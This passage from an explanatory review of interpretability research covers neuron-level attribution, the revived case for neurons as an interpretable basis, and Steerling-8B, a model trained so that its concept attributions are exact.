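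The result required changing both the unit being scored and the scoring formula. Earlier comparisons had scored the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output. Scoring the neurons inside the layer instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers suggest that this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages concepts to line up with individual neurons during training. The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits with integrated gradients, but RelP closed the gap. So part of the evidence against neurons came from the scoring method used in the comparisons.

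The same paper traces how Llama answers 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, changing a single neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The account of the question about Dallas is less complete. Of 257 neurons with high scores, the researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and grouped them by hand. The groups mostly had the expected effects, but choosing neurons by their descriptions makes plausibility a criterion again, and most of the 257 remain unexplained.

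In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, also returned to neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons can steer a model about as well as trained methods, though classifiers trained on labelled examples are usually better at detecting harmful text.

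Researchers at the company Goodfire reached similar conclusions that autumn. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the classic examples of tangled neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The article also reports that Nanda doubts such work can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could play a harmful part in combination with another.

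If these findings hold up, attribution becomes simpler because a score for a neuron refers to part of the actual network. Researchers would not have to ask whether a transcoder has reproduced the network's mechanism or what is hidden in its error terms. They would still have to test the scores, because a neuron with one clear meaning may have no measurable effect on a particular answer.

The demand for complete explanations may also be weakening. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from fully decomposing networks towards safety research likely to have an impact within about 18 months.

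### Models trained to fit their attributions

A more radical proposal is to change the network so that the simple scores are correct. Madsen and colleagues, whose last author, Julius Adebayo, also worked on the 2018 randomisation tests, argue that ordinary training does not optimise for gradients that are informative about large changes or for sensible responses to missing words. They built Steerling-8B to have both properties.

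Just before the model's output, a layer represents the text in terms of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Each logit is a plain sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to the logit of token $y$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. Suppose the logit of "Rome" is 5, of which a concept for Italy contributes 3, one for ancient buildings 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. Removing the Italy concept lowers the logit by exactly 3. In a sum like this, gradient times input gives the right answer for removal, so the oldest of the formulas works because the researchers made the object linear.

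The concept layer's drawbacks seem moderate. It accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The exactness covers only the last step, not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about Italy, which is the kind of question circuit research tries to answer. A concept's label can also be incomplete, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The score would correctly predict the effect of removing that concept, but a reader relying on the label would still misunderstand why the output changed.

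Steerling-8B measures each input word's effect by hiding that word and recording the change in the logit, without needing a gradient. Training has made inputs with hidden words familiar to the model, but testing words one at a time still misses their combined effects, just as patching components one at a time misses redundant ones.
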